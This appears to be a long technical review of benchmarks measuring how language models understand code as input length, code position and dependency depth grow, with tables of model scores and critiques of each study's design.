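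On CRUXEval, accuracy was lowest when the function was 60% to 80% of the way through the input, and it held up fairly well near both ends. Researchers had seen similar dips in ordinary text. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes them to the mix of tasks in training rather than to a loss of information. Tasks that require recall over a long stretch favour the start of the input, tasks that depend on the latest text favour the end, and a model trained on both does worst in between. This explanation fits the lexical results, because a model that can copy a function from the middle of the input has not lost that information.

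### Why GPT-4.1 looked immune

GPT-4.1 scored close to 100% on SemTrace wherever the function was, although its CRUXEval score, like the other models', fell when the function was near the middle of the input. Štorek and colleagues suspected that GPT-4.1 had memorized the sums of two-digit numbers, so it only had to find each line and recall the result. To test this, they used numbers of up to six digits and 80 distractors. Position still made no difference with two or three digits. With four digits, accuracy fell by up to 31 points in the middle, and with six, it fell by up to 43% from its best score.

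Harder arithmetic alone would lower the score at every position, so the dip suggests that position matters once the sums are hard. It is less clear whether memorized answers explain the flat results. There are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, and a model that has learned to add small numbers does not need to store every answer. OpenAI's recent tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, also split numbers into pieces of at most three digits, so a four-digit sum may take GPT-4.1 more steps. If so, it applied easy lines correctly at any distance and lost accuracy only as each line required more work.

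### Copying first and calculating second

The models may have been able to understand code in the middle of an input, despite the gap between the two kinds of recall. DeepSeek Coder V2 reproduced functions with over 95% accuracy at any position and solved 96% of the SemTrace problems with no other code present. If it had copied the function out first and then worked on its copy, it should have solved about nine in ten at any position. It failed when it had to recall the function and solve the problem in one step. None of the ten models reasons at length before answering, as many models now do.

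Models predict what code does much better when they reason. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested models without tools on 371 Python and C++ programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted the final output of 93.0% of the shorter runs with high reasoning, and 46.2% with reasoning at its lowest setting. When asked for the values of variables partway through a loop, it scored 65.5% and 7.8%. *CWM* (2025) reports that Meta's Code World Model, which was trained on records of running programs, predicted CRUXEval outputs better when it wrote out the execution line by line or reasoned first. Neither test varied the position of the code, but both suggest that Štorek and colleagues' models had a handicap that current models can avoid by reasoning.

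But reasoning did not make mental execution reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 77.0% on longer runs of the same programs. On one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, it answered 6 of 120 questions, and the other models and settings answered none. One routine is weak evidence about libraries in general, but it resembles the code in a real repository more than a list of sums does.

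### Position effects in newer models

The closest test of how position affects newer models uses school maths problems instead of code. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) placed a problem either at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of other text. When the problem was in the middle of unrelated articles, three of the first five models tested scored within 4 points of their end-position score at every length. A fourth lost 14 points at the longest length, which could be chance with 50 problems per test, and the small Qwen 2.5 7B lost about 30.

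Position mattered more when the surrounding text resembled the problem. When the problem was placed among other maths problems without solutions, all four of the newest models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, scored 16 to 56 points lower if it was in the middle. When the surrounding problems had worked solutions, three of the four stayed within 6 points at 64,000 tokens, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro dropped 32 points.

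In many of these failures, the model seems to have answered the wrong question. Across the first five models, 76% of the wrong answers matched the solution to a surrounding problem when the real problem was in the middle of the input, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the unanswered questions may simply compete with the real one. When they added a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token input, all nine models came within 4 points of their end-position scores. This supports the idea that a model can recover by copying the relevant text forward. At 64,000 tokens, repeating the problem worked fully for only two of the four models tested.

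These results suggest that unrelated distractors, the kind Štorek and colleagues used, may hurt performance much less in current models than in older ones. But code in a repository is usually related. A billing project might contain `apply_discount`, `apply_member_discount` and an outdated copy of each, and a model could correctly trace the wrong one. Štorek and colleagues expected related code to make their results worse, but did not test this.

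### Familiar patterns in newer models

Newer models score almost perfectly on CRUXEval, but they may still rely on familiar patterns. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) changed the inputs of 684 CRUXEval functions, ten times each, and separately rewrote the code without changing what it does.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
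| Original benchmark | 99.12% | 96.78% | 99.10% |
| New inputs | 79.61% | 96.61% | 99.36% |
| Rewritten code | 76.40% | 87.92% | 95.79% |
| Renamed variables | 75.75% | 93.88% | 98.37% |
| All 10 new inputs right for a function | 56.14% | 82.75% | 97.16% |

Gemini 3 Pro was hardly affected, so a model can do very well on CRUXEval without depending on its exact examples. GPT-5.2 did worse than the smaller and older GPT-5 Nano on every changed version. Spiess and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's compression may have made it more robust. Another possible explanation is that the default settings they used left GPT-5.2 with little or no reasoning.

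Memory of the benchmark probably explains part of GPT-5.2's drop. When Spiess and colleagues reworded the prompt to tell the model to track types and consider errors, GPT-5.2 scored 76.17% on the original inputs and 75.98% on the new ones, so its advantage on the original inputs almost disappeared. In about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, the new prompt led it to predict errors that did not occur, but that is too few to explain a 23-point fall. The original prompt's familiar wording may have led the model to recall memorized answers.

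Real repositories add the problem of finding the relevant code. In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid the expected value in tests from 14 Python projects and asked models to predict it. One question asks for the shape of a temperature grid in a climate library, and the answer, (90, 180, 1), depends on definitions in several files. Even when the prompt contained only files that the test runs, the best of seven models, DeepSeek-R1, was right 69.1% of the time. When Wang and colleagues changed the test inputs, every model's score fell, DeepSeek-R1's to 65.0% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 66.6% to 58.8%. They attribute the falls to memorization, but the tool that changed the inputs had instructions to make the tests more complex, so some of the new questions may have been harder.

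In a second task, the models had to list the files that a test runs. When the prompt contained no irrelevant files, 95% of the files DeepSeek-R1 listed were correct, but it listed only 36% of the files it should have. A limit of 20,000 tokens may partly explain the low figure, because it could have kept some of the files out of the prompt. Even so, finding code in a repository is harder than the lexical test suggests. In that test, Štorek and colleagues labelled every line with a unique key, so the model never had to decide which code was relevant.

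### When a tool can run the code

A programmer who wants to know what `apply_discount` returns for 999 cents can run it, and so can a model with the right tools. Running Python would solve every SemTrace problem instantly. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared running code, simulating it and reasoning in ordinary language on 40 kinds of algorithmic task. Running code that the model had written beat reasoning in ordinary language by 31.6 percentage points. When the model simulated its code instead of running it, the advantage was only 0.15 points.

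A tool replaces only part of semantic recall, though. The model must still choose which function to run and on which input. Running `invoice_total` on the usual order returns 3650, but the model needs the cost of the goods to work out the delivery charge from that total. Some code cannot run without a live database or a customer's account, and a reviewer checking a change often has to predict its effect on untested inputs.

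Training a model to predict execution has not clearly helped it work on whole repositories. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites an experiment by Meta with an 8-billion-parameter version of its Code World Model. Training on records of running Python programs raised the model's CRUXEval output score from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its SWE-bench Verified score went from 18.6% to 18.4%. The two abilities may be largely separate, or a model this small may fail at other steps of a repair, such as finding the right file, before its knowledge of execution can help.

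## How performance changes as the input grows

Inputs reached about 16,000 tokens in Štorek and colleagues' experiments and about 17,500 in CoreCodeBench, where prompt length had little to do with the score. Other benchmarks use inputs of up to a million tokens, and their best-known results are steep falls in accuracy. Whether such a fall shows weaker comprehension depends largely on how the researchers made the input longer.

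One way to grow the input is padding, which surrounds the same task with distractor code. For version B of the invoice task, a benchmark builder could keep `invoice.py` and `pricing.py` in the prompt and add the company's payroll and shipping code until the prompt reached a million tokens. The model would still need one fact from one file, so any fall in its score would come from the added code.

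The other way is to draw tasks from larger repositories. A billing system of a million tokens might apply different taxes in 30 countries, so its `invoice_total` would depend on more files. If scores fell, the cause could be the longer input or the harder tasks. Only padding isolates length, and only when the same tasks appear at every length. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) describes a simple version with ordinary text. The experiments kept a passage of up to 256 tokens that contained the answer, and added unrelated passages before it until the input reached as many as 2,048 tokens.

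Performance also depends on what the padding contains. In *MUDDLE* (2026), a test with text documents, GPT-5-mini did almost as well with random documents added as with none, but somewhat worse with documents of the same length on the question's topic. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that the first few confusing documents lower accuracy the most. When they made up 20% to 80% of the input, their exact share mattered little, but cutting the input from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens consistently improved accuracy. Padding from the same repository is probably more like the confusing documents than the random ones.

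Adding search results does more than lengthen the input, because a longer list is more likely to include the code the model needs. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved code from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, Qwen 2.5 14B's score on predicting test values rose from 36.0% to 40.3%, but the score of its code-specialised version fell from 40.4% to 37.8%.

### LongCodeBench: questions and bugs up to a million tokens

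LongCodeBench, by Rando and colleagues, uses both methods. Its question-answering task, LongCodeQA, uses larger repositories to make the input longer. Only 3.99% of the GitHub issues that GPT-4 considered yielded questions that passed the filters, leaving 443 questions about 98 Python repositories. Each prompt contains the whole repository, with its files in alphabetical order, followed by the question. Rando and colleagues checked 54 questions by hand and found that 52 required research in the code.

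The bug-fixing task, LongSWE-Bench, has 100 bugs at each of six input lengths, all from GitHub issues with unit tests. The prompt contains every file that the developers' fix changed, padded to the target length with random files from the same repository. However, Rando and colleagues do not match the bugs across lengths, and the bugs come from 12 repositories at 32,000 tokens but only 7 at a million.

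The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly and of bugs fixed, rounded to whole numbers.

| Task and model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 62 | 66 | 69 | 63 | 70 | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66 | 70 | 72 | 67 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 73 | 74 | 78 | 72 | 79 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 71 | 72 | 68 | 68 | 70 |
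| **Bugs** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |

Rando and colleagues highlight two drops in their abstract, which come from different tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on bug fixing fell from 29% to 3% between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens. Qwen2.5's accuracy on question answering rose slightly with length up to 512,000 tokens, then fell from 70.2% to 40% at a million.

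Qwen's score probably fell because the model could not use the longer input, although its context window was nominally large enough. Harder questions cannot explain the fall, because GPT-4.1 scored about the same on both sets. The fall is also too large to be mostly chance, given 47 questions at one length and 50 at the other.

Claude's fall is harder to interpret, because some of its longest prompts may not have fit in its context window. Rando and colleagues give the window as 256,000 tokens, but Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) give it as 200,000 in *LONGCODEU*. The prompts in the 256K group averaged 62 files of about 4,200 tokens each, or roughly 260,000 tokens. The question prompts in the same group averaged only about 170,000 tokens, and Claude did as well on them as it did at 32,000. This problem does not affect the fall from 29% to 15% by 128,000 tokens, which is larger than chance would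 usually produce.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are better evidence that length hurts repair. It fixed about a quarter of the bugs at every length up to 256,000 tokens, but only 12% and 7% at the two longer lengths. Missing code was not the cause, since the prompts always included the files to change. The model could have overlooked the right file, misunderstood it or written a bad fix, and the score does not show which.

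Writing the correction is an obstacle because the model must produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add, and one wrong line number can make it unusable. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks padded to 64,000 tokens, with every necessary file included. Qwen3-Coder 30B solved 7% and GPT-5-nano none, although GPT-5-nano solved 31% when it worked as an agent. Many patches had wrong line numbers or changed files that did not exist.

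Raju and colleagues conclude that long inputs exceed what current models can reason over. But they did not run the same single-prompt test with a short input, so the models might have done as badly on one. GPT-4.1's results on LongSWE-Bench suggest this, because it fixed 1% of the bugs even at 32,000 tokens, where the older GPT-4o fixed 11%.

Part of the difficulty in LongCodeQA may come from the number of files rather than the number of tokens. Rando and colleagues split each length group by average file size, and Gemini 2 Flash was more accurate on the repositories with longer files in five of the six groups. At a given total length, a repository with longer files has fewer of them, so the model may have had fewer connections between files to follow. The repositories also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

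### What the multiple-choice format hides

The stable scores on LongCodeQA do not necessarily mean that models understood the repositories. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) reran part of the benchmark with the answer options shuffled, and again with no options, using another model to judge the free-form answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.0% with options at 32,000 tokens and 76.6% at 512,000, but 53.1% and 44.7% without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested up to 128,000 tokens, scored between 73.7% and 80.5% with options and between 42.5% and 46.7% without.

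Guessing explains part of the gap. If Gemini knew the answer to 53.1% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest, it would score about 65% with four options, so guessing explains roughly half of its 24-point advantage at 32,000 tokens and less than half of Claude's advantage. Models can also check each option against the code, which is easier than working out the answer themselves. But a question written for four options may be too vague without them, so the lower scores probably understate comprehension.

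Researchers disagree about what LongCodeQA's questions measure. Rando and colleagues present the benchmark as a comprehension test, whereas Paul, Helm and colleagues (2026), in *OctoLong*, use it to test models' "pure recall abilities". Models may well be able to answer many of the questions just by finding the relevant passage and matching it to an option.

### The same questions at six lengths

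Maharaj and colleagues also wrote 114 questions about four popular Java projects and asked each one with different amounts of code, from 32,000 to about a million tokens. Because the questions stay the same, these scores are easier to compare across lengths than LongCodeQA's. From the shortest length to the longest, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 84.2% to 80.7% with answer options and from 71.9% to 69.3% without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without options fell from 64.0% to 53.5%, but it rose from 57.9% to 73.7% between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, so differences of ten points may be noise.

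The scores may have stayed flat because the models answered many of the questions from memory at every length. Kafka and Elasticsearch, two of the four projects, are famous, and some of the questions concern general Java features. Maharaj and colleagues did not test the models without any code. They also cut each repository down to the target length, and they do not say that the shorter versions always kept the code needed for the answer.

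A second experiment deals with part of this problem. Maharaj and colleagues placed the code needed for each answer at the start, middle or end of a large amount of unrelated code. The table shows open-ended accuracy on the Java questions for the two models with the largest changes.

| Model and position of the needed code | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, start | 62.3% | 60.5% | 52.6% |
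| Llama 3.1 405B, end | 65.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Granite 4 8B, start | 57.0% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| Granite 4 8B, end | 64.9% | 56.1% | 64.0% |

With the code at the end, neither model was clearly worse at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. With the code at the start, both lost accuracy as the input grew. The questions and the needed code were identical, so for these models the decline looks like a failure to find or retain the code rather than a failure to understand it. Štorek and colleagues also found that position mattered more than the presence of other code.

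Maharaj and colleagues also inserted a single irrelevant piece of code. They report that models are brittle when such code is present, but their figures show little effect. Llama 3.1 405B scored 76.3% on the Java questions at 128,000 tokens before the insertion and between 76.3% and 78.1% after it.

### LongCodeU: eight separate skills

LongCodeU aims to test understanding without requiring the model to write new code. Li and colleagues built 3,983 examples, each containing up to 128,000 tokens of code or documentation, from 116 Python repositories created after June 2024. The eight tasks include listing every function in the input, finding the lines that change a given variable, and finding the functions that a given function calls. The score is roughly the share of the correct answer that the model returned.

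Li and colleagues average results over nine models and all the tasks, and conclude that performance drops dramatically beyond 32,000 tokens. Results for individual models and tasks are much more varied.

| Task and model | Under 8K | 8–16K | 16–32K | 32–64K | 64–128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **List every function** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 68.2 | 61.6 | 48.6 | 31.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 55.5 | 46.4 | 27.5 | 15.5 |
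| **Find the lines that change a variable** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 85.6 | 87.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0 | 66.7 | 48.0 | 49.3 | 22.7 |
| **Find the functions that a function calls** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 65.4 | 74.0 | 75.6 | 67.3 | 74.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.1 | 27.6 | 47.9 | 25.5 | 10.0 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell steadily as the input grew on only one of the three tasks, listing every function. The answer to that task gets much longer with the input, since a file of 5,000 tokens may contain 20 functions and an input of 100,000 tokens several hundred. The answers to the other two tasks stay short, and GPT-4o did about as well on them with 100,000 tokens as with 5,000.

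In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude's scores fell on all three tasks, often before 16,000 tokens. This is puzzling because Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered LongCodeQA questions equally well at 32,000 and 256,000 tokens. Their reference for the model leads to the page for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, so it is not certain which one they tested.

Li and colleagues found that tasks about relations between functions were the hardest. GPT-4o averaged 71.6 on finding the functions that a given function calls, compared with about 87 on the two tasks about the code inside a single function. It scored 48.9 when it saw only a description of the calling function, and about 44 when it had to find the five functions most similar to a given function or description.

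Input length explains little of the difficulty in choosing which functions to call. Given only a description, GPT-4o scored 44.4 with under 8,000 tokens of code and 52.4 with 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. The low scores may partly reflect ambiguity, because a programmer working from the same description could sensibly call different functions from the ones the developers chose.

By contrast, GPT-4o's score for finding functions similar to a given one fell from 72.5 to 34.4 as the input grew. But the correct answers are the five functions ranked most similar by an embedding model, which converts code into numbers for comparison. A larger input contains more functions that are almost equally similar, so a reasonable choice is more likely to count as wrong.

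Some mistakes look like failures of comprehension. In one example, GPT-4o was asked to find the functions that `list` calls and returned `stream_async` instead of the nearly identical `stream`. Li and colleagues also withheld the code on two tasks, using older repositories that models might have seen in training. Models scored far lower than they did with the code, so they were using the input, at least on those tasks.

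### LoCoBench: difficulty that rises with length

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LoCoBench*, avoided public code by generating 1,000 projects in ten programming languages. Each project provides one scenario in each of eight categories, for 8,000 in total:

- understanding the architecture
- restructuring code across files
- adding a feature
- investigating a bug
- continuing work over several sessions
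- explaining code
- testing how components work together
- finding security weaknesses

A model cannot have memorized these projects, a clear advantage over LongCodeBench. But the design ties length to difficulty. "Easy" scenarios have 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, "medium" ones up to 200,000, "hard" ones up to 500,000 and "expert" ones up to a million. Qiu and colleagues also select files for their relevance to the task, so a longer input contains more that the model needs to understand. They report that scores fall from easy to expert, but the cause could be the length of the input or the amount the model has to understand.

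It is also unclear how many scenarios reach the longest lengths. The projects average 14,559 lines, and the largest have a little over 40,000. At about ten tokens per line, the average project would have about 146,000 tokens and the largest a little over 400,000, still below the expert range. Yet Qiu and colleagues put a quarter of the projects in that range.

The scoring adds a further complication. Qiu and colleagues combine 17 measures into four groups, each scaled from 0 to 1, and then calculate a score out of 5:

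LoCoBench Score = 5 × (0.4 × engineering + 0.3 × correctness + 0.2 × code quality + 0.1 × use of long context)

Suppose an answer scores 0.8 for engineering, 0.8 for code quality and 0.5 for its use of the context. With perfect correctness, its total would be 4.15. If it compiles but fails every test, its correctness score might be 0.25 and its total about 3.0. A program that does not work can therefore lose only about a quarter of its score, whereas on LongSWE-Bench it would get zero.

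One of the engineering measures falls with the complexity of the project even if the model makes no mistakes. Dependency Traversal Accuracy averages this value over all the dependencies in a project:

(correct use × awareness of the surrounding dependencies) / (depth + 1)

A model scores 1 for perfectly handling a dependency at depth 0 and 0.25 for one at depth 3. If larger projects have deeper dependencies, even a perfect model would score lower on them. Qiu and colleagues later rescale each measure between its lowest and highest values, which may reduce this effect.

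Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made the best use of the long context. Models generally did worst at investigating bugs and continuing work over several sessions. These results can help compare models on the same scenarios, but they don't measure how input length affects any one model's performance.

### Whether the decline has shrunk

On multiple-choice questions about code, the decline has almost disappeared in strong models. In December 2025, Amazon published LongCodeBench scores at a million tokens. Its Nova 2 models scored 84%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 82%, and the older Nova 1 Premier 42%. The scores are all multiples of two, which is consistent with LongCodeQA's 50 questions at that length, so the gap between 82% and 84% is a single question. GPT-4.1 had already reached 80% on this set, which leaves little room to tell newer models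 apart.

Harder retrieval tests still show large differences between models. *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) compares models on MRCR v2, in which a model must pick out one of eight similar passages from a long conversation. At about a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%. Gemini scored 82% on the code questions, which probably don't require a model to tell apart many similar passages. Working in a repository with several versions of `apply_discount` might require that.

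*LEAPS* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Scores on older recall tasks are close to the maximum and fall little as the input grows, while scores on its new tests, which cover learning patterns and tracking changing information, fall more. Neither of these two tests uses code, so they show only that a model can have a flat recall score and still be weak at other tasks.

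There is less evidence from 2026 on bug fixing from a single long prompt. Raju and colleagues tested only small models at one length, so the strongest current models may no longer show the drop in performance that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed beyond 256,000 tokens.

Paul and colleagues show that training can reduce the problem. They collected Python files and the code those files call, following the calls into other projects for up to ten steps. This material made up 12% of the text they used to extend the context windows of small Qwen3 models. These models did better on repository-level code understanding than versions trained on a conventional mix.

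They also measured how much code depends on distant text. Two open models predicted the last 8,000 tokens of each sample, once with everything before them and once with only the nearest few thousand tokens. In code from a single repository, only 1.82% of the predicted tokens became at least seven times as likely when the models had the full input. In the collected files, about 7% did. A stronger model might use more distant connections, but most tokens in ordinary code seem to be predictable from nearby text. The few exceptions can still determine whether a program works, as the 500 in `invoice_total` does.

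## How performance changes as the chain of dependencies grows

A task can be hard because the input is long or because the answer depends on several linked facts. The invoice program has fewer than 300 tokens, but a model must combine five facts to work out what a customer pays for one item priced at 999 cents with a 10% discount. `send_invoice` bills whatever `invoice_total` returns, `invoice_total` calls `apply_discount`, the program imports `apply_discount` from `pricing.py`, `apply_discount` drops fractions of a cent, and `invoice_total` adds 500. The customer pays 1399 cents. If the same program were part of a million-token codebase, a model would need only one line to answer a question about the delivery charge.

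To measure the effect of depth, researchers have to lengthen the chain without changing much else. When CoreCodeBench raised the call depth from two to three, the deeper problems also had more functions to write, so it did not isolate the effect of depth. In other studies, the model has to follow a chain but write almost nothing, usually one value or a list of files.

### One, two and three calls

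An early example is the Code.Run task in *∞Bench* (2024), in which a model must give the result of a chain of small functions up to ten levels deep. Each function adds or subtracts a number and calls at most one other.

*Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs* (Assogba and Ren, 2024) tests chains of function calls without arithmetic. In the one-step task, a function returns a random string, and the model completes a line of test code with that string. In the two-step task, the function calls a second function that returns the string, and the three-step task adds another function between them. The function names are also random, so a model cannot guess or remember the answer. Assogba and Ren filled the prompt to 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens with unrelated HumanEval functions and added up to five distractors of the same form that return other strings.

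The table shows results for five models with 8,000 tokens and five distractors. Each score is the share of problems for which at least one of three answers was right. The last two columns show how much of the score remained after each added step.

| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Kept at step two | Kept at step three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 91% | 99% |
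| GPT-4o mini | 99.2% | 83.9% | 52.5% | 85% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 96.8% | 64.4% | 47.5% | 67% | 74% |
| StarCoderBase 7B | 99.1% | 56.8% | 33.4% | 57% | 59% |
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | 98.1% | 45.8% | 21.5% | 47% | 47% |

All five models could find a single function almost perfectly, so the losses on multi-step tasks came from following the dependencies between functions. Longer contexts made this harder. With five distractors, GPT-4o mini's three-step score fell from 77.7% at 2,000 tokens to 52.5% at 8,000, while its one-step score stayed above 99%. Testing retrieval of a single fact can therefore fail to show that longer contexts reduce a model's performance.

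These models are old, and they had to answer without reasoning first because Assogba and Ren were studying code completion in an editor, where speed matters.

The order of the functions also mattered. Assogba and Ren report that scores fell by up to a factor of two when a function called another that appeared later in the prompt, though some drops were larger. At 2,000 tokens, StarCoderBase 7B solved 90.0% of the two-step problems when the called function came first and 38.1% when it came second. GPT-4o lost at most 12.3 percentage points. In the three-step task the pattern was less regular, and GPT-4o mini sometimes did better with one call to a later function than with none.

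One possible reason is that these models process each token using only the text before it, so when they reach the call, they have not yet processed the called function's definition. In the invoice program, `send_invoice` comes before `invoice_total`, and a benchmark that lists files alphabetically, as LongCodeQA does, would put `invoice.py` before `pricing.py`. Both calls would then come before the definitions of the functions they call. Python runs the program correctly in either order, so part of the apparent difficulty with depth comes from reading order.

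Assogba and Ren then added a comment above each function that named the functions it calls and the functions that call it. Averaged over all the models, the three-step score rose from 46.9% to 76.8%, and some scores tripled. Most of the gain came from naming the callers. The comments covered the whole chain, so the one above the last function named the first, which could turn three steps into a single search. But comments that named only the next function in the chain provided most of the benefit. When every function came before its callers, these shorter comments raised the score from 48.6% to 70.4%, and the full comments raised it to 73.9%.

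### Chains in real test suites

RepoReasoner, Wang and colleagues' benchmark of hidden test values and file lists, uses dependency chains from real code, which pass through classes, settings and default values. To build it, they started with 100 Python repositories and used a GPT-4-driven tool to install each one and run its tests. During the runs, they recorded which file each function call came from and which file it went to. Only 15 repositories passed all their tests and produced usable traces, and 14 of them supplied the final 858 value questions and 169 file-list questions.

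Wang and colleagues also sampled 100 questions and checked by hand whether each required knowledge of the repository. They do not report how many failed, but they give the question about the temperature grid as an example that passed. Its test already contains 90 and 180, so a model has to follow the chain only for the final 1 in (90, 180, 1).

The table shows the share of values each model predicted correctly, first with the files that the test runs and then with files from a keyword search, both up to 10,000 tokens. The last two columns show precision and recall for the file lists, with no irrelevant files in the prompt. Precision is the share of listed files that were correct, and recall is the share of correct files that the model listed.

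| Model | Value, right files given | Value, files from search | File list, precision | File list, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 58.5% | 95.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.6% | 54.1% | 91.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4% | 53.9% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.7% | 50.7% | 91.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 51.9% | 40.4% | 29.5% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.8% | 36.0% | 41.3% | 29.2% |
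| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | 46.8% | 34.1% | 90.8% | 37.0% |

Relying on a search lowered the models' scores by 8 to 15 points, but even with the right files they missed between 31% and 53% of the values. Some of these misses were not failures to follow the code. Wang and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers and found that 50.0% to 82.9% gave a wrong value, depending on the model. The rest had formatting errors, such as missing quotation marks, or gave a variable's name instead of its value. Formatting accounted for 35.3% of Qwen2.5 14B's errors.

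In the file-list task, Wang and colleagues also mixed in irrelevant files, so that only a quarter or half of the 20,000 tokens came from files the test runs. DeepSeek-R1's recall was 33.9% when a quarter of the tokens were relevant, 37.3% when half were, and 35.7% with no irrelevant files. If the model had missed files mainly because they did not fit in the prompt, its recall should have risen much more as the share of relevant files grew.

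Wang and colleagues conclude that models identify the files a test imports directly and miss those further along the chain. The high precision and low recall make this plausible, but recall could also be low because traces include small helper files that a programmer might not think to list. Measuring recall at each distance from the test would help distinguish the two explanations. Wang and colleagues recorded how many times each test crosses from one file to another, but did not break down either task's scores by that number. RepoReasoner therefore shows that real chains are hard for models, but does not measure how much each added link lowers scores.

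*LooGLE v2* (2025) varies call depth while holding input length constant, with 100 questions at each of three depths. Qwen2.5 32B scored 30% at depth two, 28% at three and 20% at four. Llama 3.1 8B scored 31%, 29% and 23%, and GLM-4 9B stayed at 22% to 23%. This is the right design, but with 100 questions per depth a ten-point gap could be chance, and models that score only 30% at the easiest depth can't drop much further.

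### Several inputs at one step

A function can also depend on several others at once, which makes the call tree wider but not deeper. In a fourth task by Assogba and Ren, the first function calls two others and joins their strings. This task's chain is no deeper than the two-step task's, but every model scored lower on it than on the three-step task. Averaged over all lengths and numbers of distractors, GPT-4o mini scored 95.6% on two steps, 85.0% on three and 68.9% on the joining task. StarCoderBase 7B scored 80.3%, 66.7% and 14.4%. The joined answer is twice as long, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. But a third of the wrong answers consisted of just one of the two strings, as if the model had followed only one of the calls.

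Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, found a similar pattern in real code. Their benchmark, RepoReason (distinct from RepoReasoner), hides 2,492 test values from seven Python libraries. They changed the test inputs so that models could not recall the answers. The models were agents that could search and read files but not run them. For each hidden value, Li and colleagues worked backwards through the recorded run to find the code that affected it. They counted the lines in the functions involved, the statements executed and the separate inputs that determined the result.

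Accuracy fell as each of the three counts rose, but only the number of inputs still had a statistically significant link with accuracy after controlling for the other two. In one failure, an agent listed the paths through a network correctly but ignored the test's limit of two connections per path.

The relationship is weak, though. The strongest correlation, GPT-5.2's −0.234, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether the model succeeded. Li and colleagues also left out calls more than three levels below the test, so their results have little bearing on long chains.

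*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) tests whether models can call a set of functions in the right order and pass results between them, without reading the functions' code. With the number of required functions held at ten, GPT-5 succeeded nearly 90% of the time at a dependency depth of one and less than 30% at depths of four to eight. Its score rose slightly at depths of eight and nine, where the calls form a single line and the model has fewer choices at each step. Depth therefore made the tasks harder, and branching seems to have added to the difficulty.

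### Whether each link costs the same

If every link fails independently at the same rate, a model should keep the same fraction of its score at each step, as pⁿ assumes for functions. The two StarCoderBase models in the first table fit this well, but GPT-4o mini lost proportionally more at the third step than at the second, and GPT-4o lost almost nothing at the third. These figures are a rough guide, because three attempts per problem hide small losses on the easier tasks.

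*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) contains a better test. Its prompts define one-line functions, such as `lamp(x)`, which returns x + 2, and ask for the value of up to eight nested calls. The experiment split the chain among several prompts, passing each answer on to the next. Four open models could reliably handle two or three levels at a time. At depth eight, they scored 24% to 51% with prompts of that size and 43% to 99% with one level per prompt. With a constant loss per level, the two scores would match, because each would be the product of the same eight probabilities. Errors within a single answer therefore grew faster than a constant loss per level would produce.

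Listing the chain of calls in the prompt changed accuracy by at most 9 points on average, much less than the comments did in Assogba and Ren's study. Models in that study had to find the next function among distractors, whereas the models here had to carry out the calculation.

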